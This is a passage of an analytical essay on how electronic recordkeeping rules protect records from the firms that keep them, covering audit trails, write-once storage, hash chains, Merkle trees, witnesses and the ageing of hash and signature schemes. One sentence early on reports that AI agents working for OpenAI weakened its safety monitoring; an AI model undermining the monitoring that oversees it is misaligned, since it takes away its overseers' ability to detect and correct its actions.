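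Certification can also discourage repairs. Because a validation applies to an exact version, a vendor that fixes a security flaw may lose coverage for the module until the programme processes the update. NIST treats data protected by unvalidated cryptography as unprotected, so a federal agency could formally be worse off with the patched module than with the flawed one. An examiner can avoid some of these problems by checking the version and settings in use as well as the certificate. DEA's outside audit goes further because it covers the whole application, including who can change a prescription before and after the software signs it.

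## Whether records must be protected from the firm that keeps them

Nearly every firm that stores prescriptions or order tickets has a system administrator who can change any of them. The administrator needs full rights over the software, the database and the logs to repair faults, restore backups and move records to new machines. Because the administrator also runs the safeguards that stop clerks from changing records, those safeguards do not stop the administrator from doing so.

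A firm can guard against one administrator altering its logs by sending them to a second machine run by a different administrator, but this doesn't help if managers order both administrators to alter the logs. The threat may also come from software inside the firm. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that AI agents working for it had weakened its safety monitoring.

Rules that give similar protection against fire, intruders or a dishonest clerk differ widely when the suspect is an administrator or the firm itself.

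### Rewriting a ticket and its trail

In many systems, an order ticket is a row in one database table and its audit trail is a few rows in another. Suppose that user 417 changed the customer on a ticket from A to B on 9 March, and that in May the head of trading asks an administrator to hide the change. The administrator writes "customer B" into the row that records the ticket's creation and deletes the later rows. An examiner who asks for the original then receives a ticket for customer B with an audit trail that shows no changes.

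This breaks the 2022 rule, which requires a "complete" trail of every modification, but little in the rule would stop the administrator or expose the change afterwards. According to the SEC, the system's automatic check is meant to ensure that it captures a record completely and accurately on arrival. The firm also runs the backup. The SEC accepts redundancy within a single system, such as an array of disks, and that would copy the alteration too. The person who promises to retrieve records for the regulator can be one of the firm's own executives, and an outsider in that role promises only to download what the system holds. The separate duty to account for entries and changes applies only to write-once systems.

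The regulator's best argument would come from the last element of the trail, which works as a general standard. A government lawyer could argue that records are not authentic and reliable if an administrator can rewrite their trail without being detected. The testable part doesn't help the regulator, because this system recreates altered tickets perfectly as long as nobody has altered the trail, so it would pass the dummy-ticket test.

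The SEC said it designed the audit-trail requirement to provide "the same level of protection as the WORM requirement". That is roughly true for tampering by a clerk, but the protection is weaker against an administrator, and a firm that has moved entirely to audit trails no longer has a write-once copy for the SEC to consult.

### Who controls the lock

Write-once storage makes it harder for the administrator to falsify a record. Nobody can usefully edit a burned disk, so the firm would have to make a new disk with the false ticket, give it the old serial number and date, and throw the original away. It could do this because it numbers its own disks and usually holds the second copy. An intact disk therefore proves that nobody has changed it, but not that it is the one the firm made in March.

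A cloud storage lock that no customer can override gives better evidence because the provider enforces it and records when each file arrived. If the firm uploaded a replacement, the new file would carry the date of that upload. The firm could remove the original only by closing its whole account, which an examiner would almost certainly notice, or by getting help from the provider's staff.

Write-once software on a firm's own machines is weaker, since the same people control the disks, the code and the clock. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) pointed out that the security of commercial "write only" appliances depends on their operating correctly. An examiner cannot check that from the records alone. Crosby and Wallach instead wanted a log's keeper, who may be dishonest, to have to prove its good behaviour with cryptography.

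### Chaining the entries

The simplest cryptographic log is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry covers both the entry and the hash before it:

cᵢ = H(eᵢ, cᵢ₋₁)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, eᵢ is the entry at position i, and cᵢ is the chain value stored beside it. The first entry has no predecessor, so c₀ is a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros.

Suppose that a log contains only the three events in the life of the order ticket.

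| Entry | Event | Chain value |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 3 March: order system creates the ticket for customer A | c₁ = H(e₁, c₀) |
| e₂ | 9 March: user 417 changes customer A to customer B | c₂ = H(e₂, c₁) |
| e₃ | 9 April: user 417 deletes the ticket | c₃ = H(e₃, c₂) |

If the administrator edits only e₂, an examiner who recomputes c₂ gets a value that differs from the stored one. If the administrator also replaces c₂, c₃ no longer matches. Removing e₂ breaks the link between e₁ and e₃. Every later value depends on every earlier entry, so recomputing the chain always reveals a partial forgery.

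The owner of a hash-chained log can forge it without leaving errors, because calculating the hashes requires no secret. The owner can change entry e₂ and recompute every hash from there to the end. A computer that performs a million hashes a second would rebuild a chain of 80 million entries in 80 seconds. The new chain would contain no sign that it had replaced another. A hash-chained log therefore gives a regulator little protection from the firm if the firm holds the entire chain.

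One response is to add a secret key. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that takes little computation and stops an attacker who captures a machine from changing earlier log entries undetected. The logging machine and a separate trusted machine start with the same key. For each entry, the logging software uses the key to authenticate the current chain value, replaces the key with its hash, and erases the old key. An intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. Since nobody can run the hash function backwards, the intruder cannot recover the earlier keys and forge the first 500 entries.

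This protects the log against an intruder, and against an administrator who turns dishonest after the log has begun, but not against a firm that controlled the machine from the start, because the firm could have kept a copy of the first key. The scheme assumes that the machine can be trusted until somebody takes it over. Crosby and Wallach assumed instead that the party writing the log is untrusted from the beginning and may include insiders with high-level access. That assumption better fits a regulated firm whose records may become evidence against it, and it means that the check has to depend on something outside the firm.

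### Publishing a digest

Suppose the firm with the three-entry log had sent c₂ to its regulator on the evening of 9 March. When the administrator rewrites e₂ in May and recomputes the chain, the second value changes, but the regulator still has the old one. The examiner asks for the log up to 9 March, recomputes the chain and finds that the result differs from the c₂ the regulator holds.

The idea of protecting records from the firm that keeps them is older than electronic record rules for brokers. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to time-stamp a digital document*, proposed linking the hashes of documents that customers submitted to a time-stamping service, so that the service could not later insert a backdated document. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used their ideas since 1995 and published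 its current hash in the New York Times. To alter its past records unnoticed, the company would have had to replace old newspapers in libraries around the world.

A published digest protects only the entries made before it. User 417 changed the ticket at 16:45, so if the firm published the digest at 18:00, it had 75 minutes to remove the evidence. If it published a digest only at the end of each month, it would have had 22 days. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* treats the frequency of contact with the trusted machine as a "knob" that a designer can adjust to how often they expect somebody to take over the logging machine. A regulator could set the frequency of digests according to how quickly a forger would profit from a change.

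Publishing digests frequently takes little storage or money. A daily 32-byte digest amounts to about 70 kilobytes per firm over six years, or some 230 megabytes for all 3,298 broker-dealers registered in August 2025. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a design for logging the actions of AI agents, publishes much more often. It posts one digest for every 100 events to a public blockchain, at $2.30 per 100,000 events, or about a quarter of a cent per digest. The full system adds 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to a typical event, so a broker with 50,000 trades a day would need less than three seconds of processing and about 26 megabytes of storage for each day's trades.

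The same system detected every edit, deletion and reordering that the researchers tried, with no false alarms. The mathematics already implies this result, so the test mainly shows that they wrote the software correctly.

A blockchain is only one place to put a digest. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared five, and concluded that a public chain is worth using when the parties have not agreed in advance on a neutral intermediary. Otherwise a timestamping service or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler. For a broker and its examiners, the regulator is already an obvious recipient for the digest. The log itself does not need to go on a blockchain either. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) notes that blockchain-based logs need several machines to agree on each batch of entries, which adds delay and infrastructure.

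Digests cannot stop a firm from destroying its records. According to the Schneier and Kelsey paper, cryptography can reveal a deletion, but only hardware such as a write-once disk or a paper printout can prevent one. The paper cites an investigator who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. A digest also cannot restore the original, as the SEC objected in 2003, so a firm that publishes digests must still keep the full records.

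Somebody must also compare the digests with the log. Crosby and Wallach stress that a firm can tamper freely with any part of a log that it knows nobody will audit.

### Proving one record in a billion

A long hash chain is awkward to check because an examiner who has a single ticket and the latest digest needs the firm to supply every chain value between them. Crosby and Wallach calculated that these values might take up 800 megabytes for a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million. Their alternative needed about 3 kilobytes.

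The alternative is a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. The table shows a tree over eight entries. The digits in each name show which entries the hash covers, so h₅₆ covers entries 5 and 6.

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Single entries | h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(e₂), and so on to h₈ = H(e₈) |
| Pairs | h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), h₅₆ = H(h₅, h₆), h₇₈ = H(h₇, h₈) |
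| Fours | h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄), h₅₆₇₈ = H(h₅₆, h₇₈) |
| Root | R₈ = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈) |

The firm publishes only R₈. Suppose that an examiner wants to know whether entry 6, an order ticket, was in the log at that point. The firm hands over the ticket and three hashes, h₅, h₇₈ and h₁₂₃₄, which together make up an inclusion proof. The examiner then works upwards:

1. Hash the ticket to get h₆.
2. Combine h₅ and h₆ to get h₅₆.
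3. Combine h₅₆ and h₇₈ to get h₅₆₇₈.
4. Combine h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈, and compare the result with the published R₈.

If the results match, the examiner knows that this exact ticket was in the log when the firm published the root, without having seen the other seven entries.

An inclusion proof doesn't stop a firm from rewriting its whole log every night and publishing a new root each morning, because every entry in the latest version would still pass the test. The firm therefore also has to show that each version of the log extends the one before. Suppose the log had six entries when the firm published Monday's root, R₆ = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆), and eight when it published Tuesday's, R₈. The consistency proof consists of h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. The examiner recomputes R₆ from the first two hashes, then recomputes R₈ by combining h₅₆ with h₇₈ and h₁₂₃₄ with the result. If both match the published roots, the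 first six entries are the same in both versions and the firm has only added two.

If the firm had altered entry 2 on Monday night, h₁₂₃₄ would have changed, and no single value of h₁₂₃₄ could produce both published roots. The owner of such a tree can modify or remove an entry but cannot then produce the proof, so *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) is imprecise when it says that an entry, once added, "cannot be modified or removed".

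Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A tree with 30 levels of pairing holds 2³⁰ entries, or about 1.07 billion, and the proof for any entry is 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes. The equivalent check on a hash chain of that length would take about 17 gigabytes on average. A consistency proof for a log of this size contains at most 31 hashes, according to the formula in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling).

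Trees also make it easier to delete records lawfully. When a retention period ends, a firm may want or need to erase old customer data, but erasing an entry looks like tampering. In a tree, the firm can erase a whole branch and keep only that branch's top hash, which leaves the root unchanged. Crosby and Wallach extended the tree so that the firm can also prove that it removed only entries it was entitled to remove. For example, each branch could carry the latest expiry date of its entries.

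### Different logs for different readers

Laurie and colleagues specify Certificate Transparency, a large-scale use of these trees. Websites prove their identity to browsers with certificates, and public logs record which certificates exist so that a domain's owner can spot one it never requested. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator can show different clients inconsistent versions of the log, so they treat each log as a trusted third party and leave the remedy to other work.

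A dishonest broker could use the same trick by keeping two logs, one where the March ticket names customer A and another where it names customer B. It would send the first log's roots to customer A's auditor and the second log's roots to the SEC. Each log would be internally consistent, and every inclusion and consistency proof would succeed. The auditor and the SEC would discover the fraud only if they compared roots for the same day.

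Crosby and Wallach suggest two ways to make that happen. The recipients can pass roots to one another, or the firm can publish each root where everyone sees the same one, as with Surety's newspaper notice. Using independent witnesses is more systematic. A witness keeps the last root it accepted from the firm, asks for a consistency proof whenever a new root arrives, and signs the new root only if the proof succeeds. It needs to see only hashes, so it learns nothing about customers or trades.

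Suppose an examiner accepts a root only if three of five witnesses have signed it. Any two groups of three share at least one witness, so a firm could get signatures on two conflicting histories only if at least one witness signed both, which an honest witness never does. The protection therefore depends on whether the witnesses are independent, so five subsidiaries of the same bank would not provide it.

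Conflicting roots also help to assign blame if the firm has signed them, because no one else could have produced both signatures. However, *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis, had to exclude a case in which an attacker on the network replays an old message from an honest log, which makes a check fail and the log appear to be at fault. A regulator would want each signed root to include the date and the number of entries, so that an examiner could tell an outdated root from a false history.

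The method also assumes that the records have one true sequence. *VCT* (2026), a design for verifiable transcripts of conversations with AI language models, could not adopt it unchanged, because those conversations can branch and two different histories can both be genuine. Order tickets do not branch this way, but a large firm that keeps separate logs for separate systems needs to publish a root for each.

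### What each method proves

| Method | An administrator acting alone rewrites an old record | The whole firm rewrites it | Source of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit trail | No sign, if the administrator also controls the trail | No sign | The trail, if nobody has rewritten it |
| Write-once storage run by the firm | Hard, but possible by replacing a disk or bypassing the software | Possible in the same ways | The locked copy, if it survives |
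| Write-once lock run by a cloud provider | The lock blocks it | The lock blocks it, unless the provider helps | The locked copy, unless the firm closes its account |
| Hash chain or tree kept entirely by the firm | Visible only if a colleague holds an earlier digest | No sign | A separate copy |
| Hash chain or tree with digests held outside | Visible at the next check | Visible at the next check, unless the firm maintains two logs | A separate copy |
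| The same, with independent witnesses | Visible at the next check | Visible at the next check, unless witnesses collude | A separate copy |

A cloud lock and digests held outside the firm both protect records from the firm because another organisation holds something the firm cannot alter. Who that organisation is matters more here than the older distinction between preventing a change and detecting one. The two methods also combine well, since the lock keeps the original and the digest lets an examiner confirm it without trusting the cloud provider.

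### False records and missing ones

None of these methods can show whether a record was true when the firm made it. If an order ticket names the wrong customer from the start, a lock will preserve the error and a digest will confirm that nobody has changed it. Schneier and Kelsey similarly noted that an attacker who captures a machine controls what it writes from then on.

Early capture still makes forgery harder, because most forgers need hindsight. At 10:02 on 3 March nobody knows whether customer A's 500 shares will rise or fall. If the ticket enters a protected log within seconds, a dishonest trader has to guess which trades will do well in order to give them to a favoured customer. The trader can instead wait for the closing price and then fill in the name if the firm protects the ticket only at the end of the day. The SEC's audit trail does not prevent this, because it starts only when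 the record is final.

Records that are never made are an even harder problem. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals. Their system protects the events it receives but cannot guarantee that every event reaches it. Numbering the entries does not help, because an event that never enters the log gets no number.

Giving outsiders receipts helps protect some records from the firm that keeps them. When a Certificate Transparency log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp. If the log cannot later prove that it contains the certificate, the timestamp is evidence against it. A broker could attach a similar receipt to each trade confirmation. The customer would then have proof that a ticket ought to exist, and the broker could not delete it unnoticed. This works only when an outsider has a reason to keep the receipt, which is not the case for an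 internal memo about a suspicious trade or a trade the firm makes for itself on its own system.

### Writing the suspect into the rule

None of the US rules discussed so far explicitly requires that records be protected from the firm that keeps them. The SEC's write-once clause came closest in effect, but it left the firm in control of the disks. The CFTC deleted "chain of custody", the phrase in its draft closest to such a requirement. DEA's rule protects a prescription from the pharmacy only if it arrives already signed, since a pharmacy can re-sign what it signed itself. The EU's qualified archives give stronger protection because the provider, normally a separate company, holds the signing key and answers to an assessor.

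Requiring firms to protect records from themselves is a modest burden now that a firm can comply with a few bytes a day. Firms could reasonably object that few of them forge their own records and the other side of a trade usually has a copy, but nobody outside the firm has a copy of an internal review like the one in the Wells Fargo case.

A rule that sets a testable outcome could cover this danger without naming a technology. It might read, "A firm must be able to show, from information that nobody under its control can alter, that no record or audit trail has changed since the day the firm made it." To test this, an examiner could give an administrator an hour to falsify a dummy ticket and its trail by any available means, then check the result against the outside information. A firm could pass with a digest held by the regulator, a provider's lock or a custodian's copy, but not with only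 the ordinary audit trail that satisfies the 2022 rule.

A small broker might struggle to work out what to buy to comply with that clause. The regulator could spare it the design work by requiring a daily SHA-256 digest instead, but the rule would then depend on one hash function.

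## How storage and cryptography outdate each kind of rule

A rule that required a daily SHA-256 digest would be out of date as soon as somebody broke SHA-256, and digests that firms had already published might lose their value as evidence. The SEC's write-once rule aged better. Optical disks were slow and awkward by 2003, but an order ticket that a broker had burned onto one in 1998 was still as good as evidence as ever. Old storage costs firms money, while a broken cryptographic method can cast doubt on honest records, even those that nobody has touched for years.

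### How long the storage rules lasted

| Rule | What it requires or required | First official sign of age | Fate of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, 1997 | Write-once storage | Interpretation in 2003, after 6 years | Amended in 2022, after 25 years |
| CFTC, 1999 | Write-once storage | Proposal to replace it in January 2017, after some 17 years | Replaced in May 2017, after 18 years |
| FDA Part 11, 1997 | Audit trail and other controls, with no algorithm named | Partial suspension of enforcement in 2003, after 6 years | Controls unchanged after 29 years |
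| SEC transfer agents, 2001 | Detection and recovery of altered records | Proposed rewrite in September 2026, after 25 years | Still in force |
| DEA, 2010 | Dated editions of cryptographic standards | NIST's replacement of FIPS 180-3 in 2012, after 2 years | List unchanged after 16 years |

A rule's age alone proves little, since an agency may leave one unchanged because it works or because nobody has got round to revising it. Peirce wrote in her 2021 SEC statement that people could see almost two decades earlier that the write-once rule was needlessly restrictive. By that reckoning, the rule stayed in force for about 19 years after its assumptions became outdated.

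The CFTC turned its proposal into a final rule in four months. The SEC took four years to answer the 2017 petition with a proposal and another 11 months to adopt it. The CFTC was faster partly because its duty to have "appropriate systems and controls" left little to argue over, while the SEC had to settle what an audit trail contains and when it begins.

The SEC estimated that a large firm would save about $1.05 million a year in running costs by replacing its write-once archive. At that rate, the wait of just under five years between petition and amendment cost such a firm a little over $5 million, or about $100 million across the 20 large firms that the SEC expected to switch. The trade associations' later survey put the running costs three times higher, so the total is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

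For decades, staff letters and interpretations had reduced the effect of this delay. According to the SEC's *Reporting Requirements for Brokers or Dealers* (1997), a staff letter of November 1979 allowed microfiche, but the commission did not add that permission to the rule until 1997. The 1993 letter on optical disks likewise spared firms a three-and-a-half-year wait for the final rule. But a letter or interpretation cannot go beyond the rule's wording. The SEC could interpret "non-rewriteable, non-erasable" to cover a magnetic disk with a lock, and later a lock made entirely of software. The industry's main complaint was that no reading of those words would cover a database that staff update all day.

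Other rules can still prevent a firm from using newer storage after the storage rule has changed. In the 1997 release, SEC staff told brokers to keep certain penny-stock documents on paper, because separate rules required a customer's manual signature.

None of this made the stored records less trustworthy. The write-once archives of 2022 were expensive and often redundant, but they still kept records from being altered or erased, as the SEC had wanted in 1997.

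### Two ways for a hash to fail

Cryptography fails less visibly than storage does. A forger might want two order tickets, one for customer A and one for customer B, with the same hash. If the forger can prepare both tickets, the matching pair is called a collision. If somebody has already hashed customer A's ticket and the forger has to find a different ticket with the same hash, that second ticket is called a second preimage.

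Collisions are much easier to find because the forger can compare every candidate with every other. With an n-bit hash, q candidates form about q²/2 pairs, each with a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of matching. A match therefore becomes likely once q reaches roughly the square root of 2ⁿ. Finding a collision should take about 2⁸⁰ attempts for SHA-1, an older method with a 160-bit output, and about 2¹²⁸ for SHA-256.

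NIST's *Hash Functions* gives the corresponding strength against second preimages as n minus L bits, where L is the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the message. A one-gigabyte log has about 2²⁴ blocks, so L is 24.

| Attack | SHA-1 | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision, as designed | 2⁸⁰ operations | 2¹²⁸ |
| Collision, by the attack announced in 2005 | About 2⁶³ | Does not apply |
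| Second preimage of a one-gigabyte log | 2¹³⁶ | 2²³² |

A hypothetical network computing a billion billion hashes a second would do 2⁶³ operations in nine seconds and 2⁸⁰ in two weeks, but would need more than a million billion years for 2¹³⁶. SHA-1 is therefore useless against a forger who can prepare two versions of a record in advance, but still very strong against one who must match an existing record.

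Changing an existing log undetected requires a second preimage, which is a different input with the same hash. If a firm honestly hashed its March tickets with SHA-1 and gave the regulator the digest, an administrator who wants to rewrite a ticket in May has to match that digest. No known attack on SHA-1 comes close to doing this.

Collisions matter when the firm may have been dishonest before it hashed the record. A dishonest broker could prepare two versions of a record with the same hash, send the regulator that hash, and later produce whichever version suits it. NIST (2006) said that the attack mainly affected uses such as timestamping, where one party prepares a message, another signs it and third parties rely on the signature. A published digest is similar, since the firm prepares the message and the examiner relies on it.

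The Flame malware, which spread through an Iranian government network around 2010, used a collision in MD5, an even older hash function, to forge a certificate for a false Microsoft update server, according to Ars Technica's *Recent advances push Big Tech closer to the Q-Day danger zone* (2026). Order tickets are harder to forge this way than certificates or PDF files. A collision usually needs a stretch of meaningless data in both versions, which is easy to hide in a scanned document but hard in a row with a customer's name, a share count and a price.

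### The long retirement of SHA-1

SHA-1 dates from 1995. After a 2005 attack on the algorithm, NIST told federal agencies to stop relying on new SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010, but it did not disallow them until the end of 2013. Researchers published the first actual collision in 2017. In December 2022 NIST announced that agencies should stop using SHA-1 to protect anything by 31 December 2030, 25 years after the attack.

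NIST's policy follows the distinction between the two failures. According to NIST (2022), agencies should not use SHA-1 to create signatures or timestamps but may use it to verify old ones. NIST will also keep the specification available after 2030 for information protected earlier. An examiner can therefore still rely on a SHA-1 digest dated 2001 if the date is genuine.

Twelve years passed between the first serious attack on SHA-1 and the first collision, long enough for even a slow regulator to amend a rule. DEA has not amended its rule on electronic prescriptions, which depends on FIPS 180-3, the 2008 edition of the hash standard. That edition lists SHA-1 alongside SHA-256, so the rule as written would still let a pharmacy sign prescriptions with SHA-1, which NIST ruled out for new signatures 13 years ago.

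SHA-256 looks safe at present. It scrambles each block of data in 64 steps, and cryptographers measure progress by how many steps an attack can handle. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026) describes a practical attack on less than a third of the steps. The best collision attacks reach 37 steps, though only in theory. AI may shorten the warning time before the next hash function is broken. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports preliminary results that include small improvements to attacks on SHA-1, all less than tenfold.

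### Signatures in 2026

A broken signature scheme does more damage than a hash collision. Anyone who can work out the private key from the public key can sign any record with any date, and the forgery will be indistinguishable from a genuine signature made years earlier.

In RSA, a scheme from 1977 that is still widely used, the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can factor the product can get the private key. Researchers test the scheme by factoring challenge numbers. The record was 829 bits from February 2020 until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260, according to Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, an entry in a database of primes. Lu has said little about his method. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number after using the company's Claude model to adapt existing software to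 graphics chips. The run took ten days and about 30 years of chip time (Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*), which implies about 1,100 chips running at once. The record rose by 34 bits in those sixteen days, after rising by 33 in the previous six and a half years.

Current RSA keys usually have at least 2,048 bits, and *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) judged those still out of reach of ordinary computers. In November, Google DeepMind's agents made it easier to forge signatures that use 1,024-bit keys, but *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that 2,048-bit keys remained secure.

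Both assessments predate 2 December 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. One reason it gave was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Three days later Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm, described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public, and said that NIST's post-quantum standards did not share them.

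Specialists have tried to guess which schemes are affected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who infers that the common 256-bit elliptic-curve schemes are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA might do as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and says it received a briefing, advises assuming that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. A firm that signs its logs with either now has reason to doubt its signatures, but cannot tell how strong that reason is.

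NIST has standardised two post-quantum replacement signature schemes, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, and plans a third, FN-DSA. An executive order of June 2026 requires federal agencies to move their most valuable systems to post-quantum methods by 31 December 2030 for setting up encryption keys and by 31 December 2031 for signatures, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027 (Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). These dates do not bind brokers or pharmacies. The extra year for signatures makes sense for website logins, because breaking a login signature after it has been used does no harm, but a record signed in 2027 may still have to be proved authentic in court in 2034.

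Confidence in the replacements has also shifted a little. ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on some of these problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack needed vastly more computation than earlier ones against the current standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest version. The group still expected the attack to improve. It advised going ahead with the transition, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics and building systems in which any one scheme is easy to replace.

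SLH-DSA suits record keeping because it depends only on hash functions, which a hashed log already relies on, so the signature adds no new mathematical assumption. Its drawback is size, which Mattsson (2026), in *High‑level comments on additional signature schemes*, calls the main problem with NIST's current set. The smallest SLH-DSA signature is nearly 8 kilobytes, a burden for a website that sends one to every visitor, but a firm that signs one digest a day would accumulate only about 17 megabytes of signatures in six years.

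### HAWK and the speed of a withdrawal

NIST has been looking for more signature schemes. One candidate, HAWK, was fast and had signatures of only 555 bytes. In 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* listed HAWK among the candidates that advanced.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, then found an attack on HAWK that experts had missed during two years of review. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack exploits a hidden symmetry in the lattice that HAWK uses. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proved that recovering a key comes down to solving a standard lattice problem of about half the expected dimension. For the smallest version, the work needed to find a private key fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸,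 a factor of 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its security, which would have removed much of its appeal. The designers learned of the attack in June and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack (The Hacker News, 2026).

No archive was harmed, because nobody had deployed HAWK, and the flaw came to light at the right stage of NIST's process. But while cryptographers had years to watch attacks on SHA-1 improve, HAWK went from leading candidate to withdrawal in about two months, faster than any US agency could amend a rule.

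The DEA rule would be the hardest to reconcile with a switch to post-quantum signatures. It requires signatures that comply with FIPS 186-3, a 2009 standard that covers RSA, elliptic curves and the older DSA scheme. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are in separate standards from 2024. A pharmacy that followed the NSA's advice and signed its prescriptions only with ML-DSA would have better evidence but would no longer comply with the wording of the rule. It could add an ML-DSA signature to the old one, but would then have to maintain both.

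The SEC's audit-trail alternative and the CFTC's general standard name no algorithm, so a firm can switch algorithms immediately under either. Write-once storage does not depend on signatures. Neither does a plain digest in a regulator's own files, because the regulator can check a record against it directly. A regulator worried about sudden cryptographic breaks can therefore avoid much of the danger by holding the digests itself.

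### A log signed in 2027

If a rule relies on signatures, a firm can preserve old evidence by protecting it again before the signature method fails. *Evidence Record Syntax* (RFC 4998; Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007), an internet standard, describes the usual procedure.

Suppose a firm must keep a log for seven years from 1 March 2027. On that day it gets an outside timestamp on the log's hash, signed with signature scheme A. Call the result T₁:

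T₁ = Sign_A(H(log), 1 March 2027)

In September 2030, the fourth year, researchers publish an attack on scheme A and its standards body withdraws it. If the firm has been careful, it already has a second timestamp that covers the first, made with an unrelated scheme B:

T₂ = Sign_B(H(T₁), 1 March 2030)

An examiner who wants to check the log in 2033 works backwards:

1. T₂ is valid under scheme B, which is still sound, so T₁ existed by 1 March 2030.
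2. Nobody could forge a signature under scheme A on that date, so T₁ is genuine.
3. T₁ contains the hash of the log and the date 1 March 2027. The examiner hashes the log and gets the same value, so the log has not changed since then.

The later failure of scheme A does not matter, because the examiner judges each timestamp by what was possible when the next one was made.

Suppose the firm waits until 1 January 2031 to get T₂. By then anyone who understands the attack can work out the service's private key for scheme A. The head of trading could have had the log rewritten in November 2030 and a new T₁ forged with the date 1 March 2027. The service would then have issued a genuine T₂ for the forgery. In 2033 the signatures all verify, but step 2 fails because people could forge scheme A signatures by January 2031. The examiner learns only that this version of the log existed by that date,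 almost four years after the events. An honest firm that renewed late is in the same position, since its T₁ looks no different from a forged one.

Other evidence might still establish the log's integrity. If the regulator has held the log's digest since 2027, or a cloud provider recorded the upload date of a locked copy, the examiner does not need T₁.

The example assumes that everybody knows when scheme A failed. The date of withdrawal is only the latest possible date of failure, because somebody may have found the attack earlier and kept quiet. Anthropic and OpenAI have said that they will not publish their exact discovery timelines. This may be wise for security, but it means an examiner cannot tell which elliptic-curve or RSA timestamps predate the discovery. Firms can reduce this risk by obtaining timestamps under two unrelated schemes from the start. A forger would then have to break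 both, and the firm would have to keep only one more short file.

A failing hash function calls for more work. T₂ in the example covers only T₁, and T₁ covers only the log's hash. If forgers could find second preimages, they could substitute a different log with the same hash, and a new signature on top would not help. RFC 4998 therefore has the archive hash the records again, together with the old timestamps, using a stronger function, which means reading the entire archive. One processor hashing 500 megabytes a second would get through ten terabytes in under six hours, but reading them from an old jukebox of optical disks would take much longer.

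Of the rules compared here, only the EU's archiving act, with its duty to monitor algorithms, comes close to requiring renewal. A US firm could choose a signature scheme that complies with the text of the SEC's or the CFTC's rule and never review that choice, unless an examiner later decided that its records were no longer "authentic and reliable".

### Whether an outdated rule forces a useful review

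Legal scholars disagree about whether it is bad for a law to go out of date. In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws*, Ohm (2010) defended naming specific technologies in laws on police access to communications. Such a law stops fitting once people start to communicate in another way, which he considered useful because the legislature then has to debate the new case. A neutral law lets officials extend old powers to new technology without that debate.

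The history of the write-once rule partly supports him. The rule's conflict with working databases led to a petition, an addendum with details of real systems, a public argument and eventually a testable audit-trail requirement. The SEC would probably not have written that requirement in 1997, when few firms had such systems. If it had adopted a general standard at the outset, it would have had little reason to work out what it wanted from an audit trail.

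But the review took a quarter of a century, and it happened because brokers were paying for duplicate archives and their trade associations had the staff to complain. A weak algorithm creates no such pressure, because a pharmacy that signs with an outdated hash avoids the trouble of an upgrade, and a dishonest firm benefits. The regulator loses, since its evidence gets weaker, and it may not notice until a court case. DEA's unrevised list fits this pattern. Ohm's mechanism also fits surveillance better because a new way of communicating may fall outside an old surveillance law, whereas the 1997 rule prohibited any new storage method that did not meet its terms.

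*Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (Greenberg, 2016) argues, mainly from copyright law, that neutral laws often age badly too, because their drafters cannot foresee the technologies the laws will have to cover. The 1997 rule is a good example, because the SEC meant it to be neutral but had only write-once media in mind.

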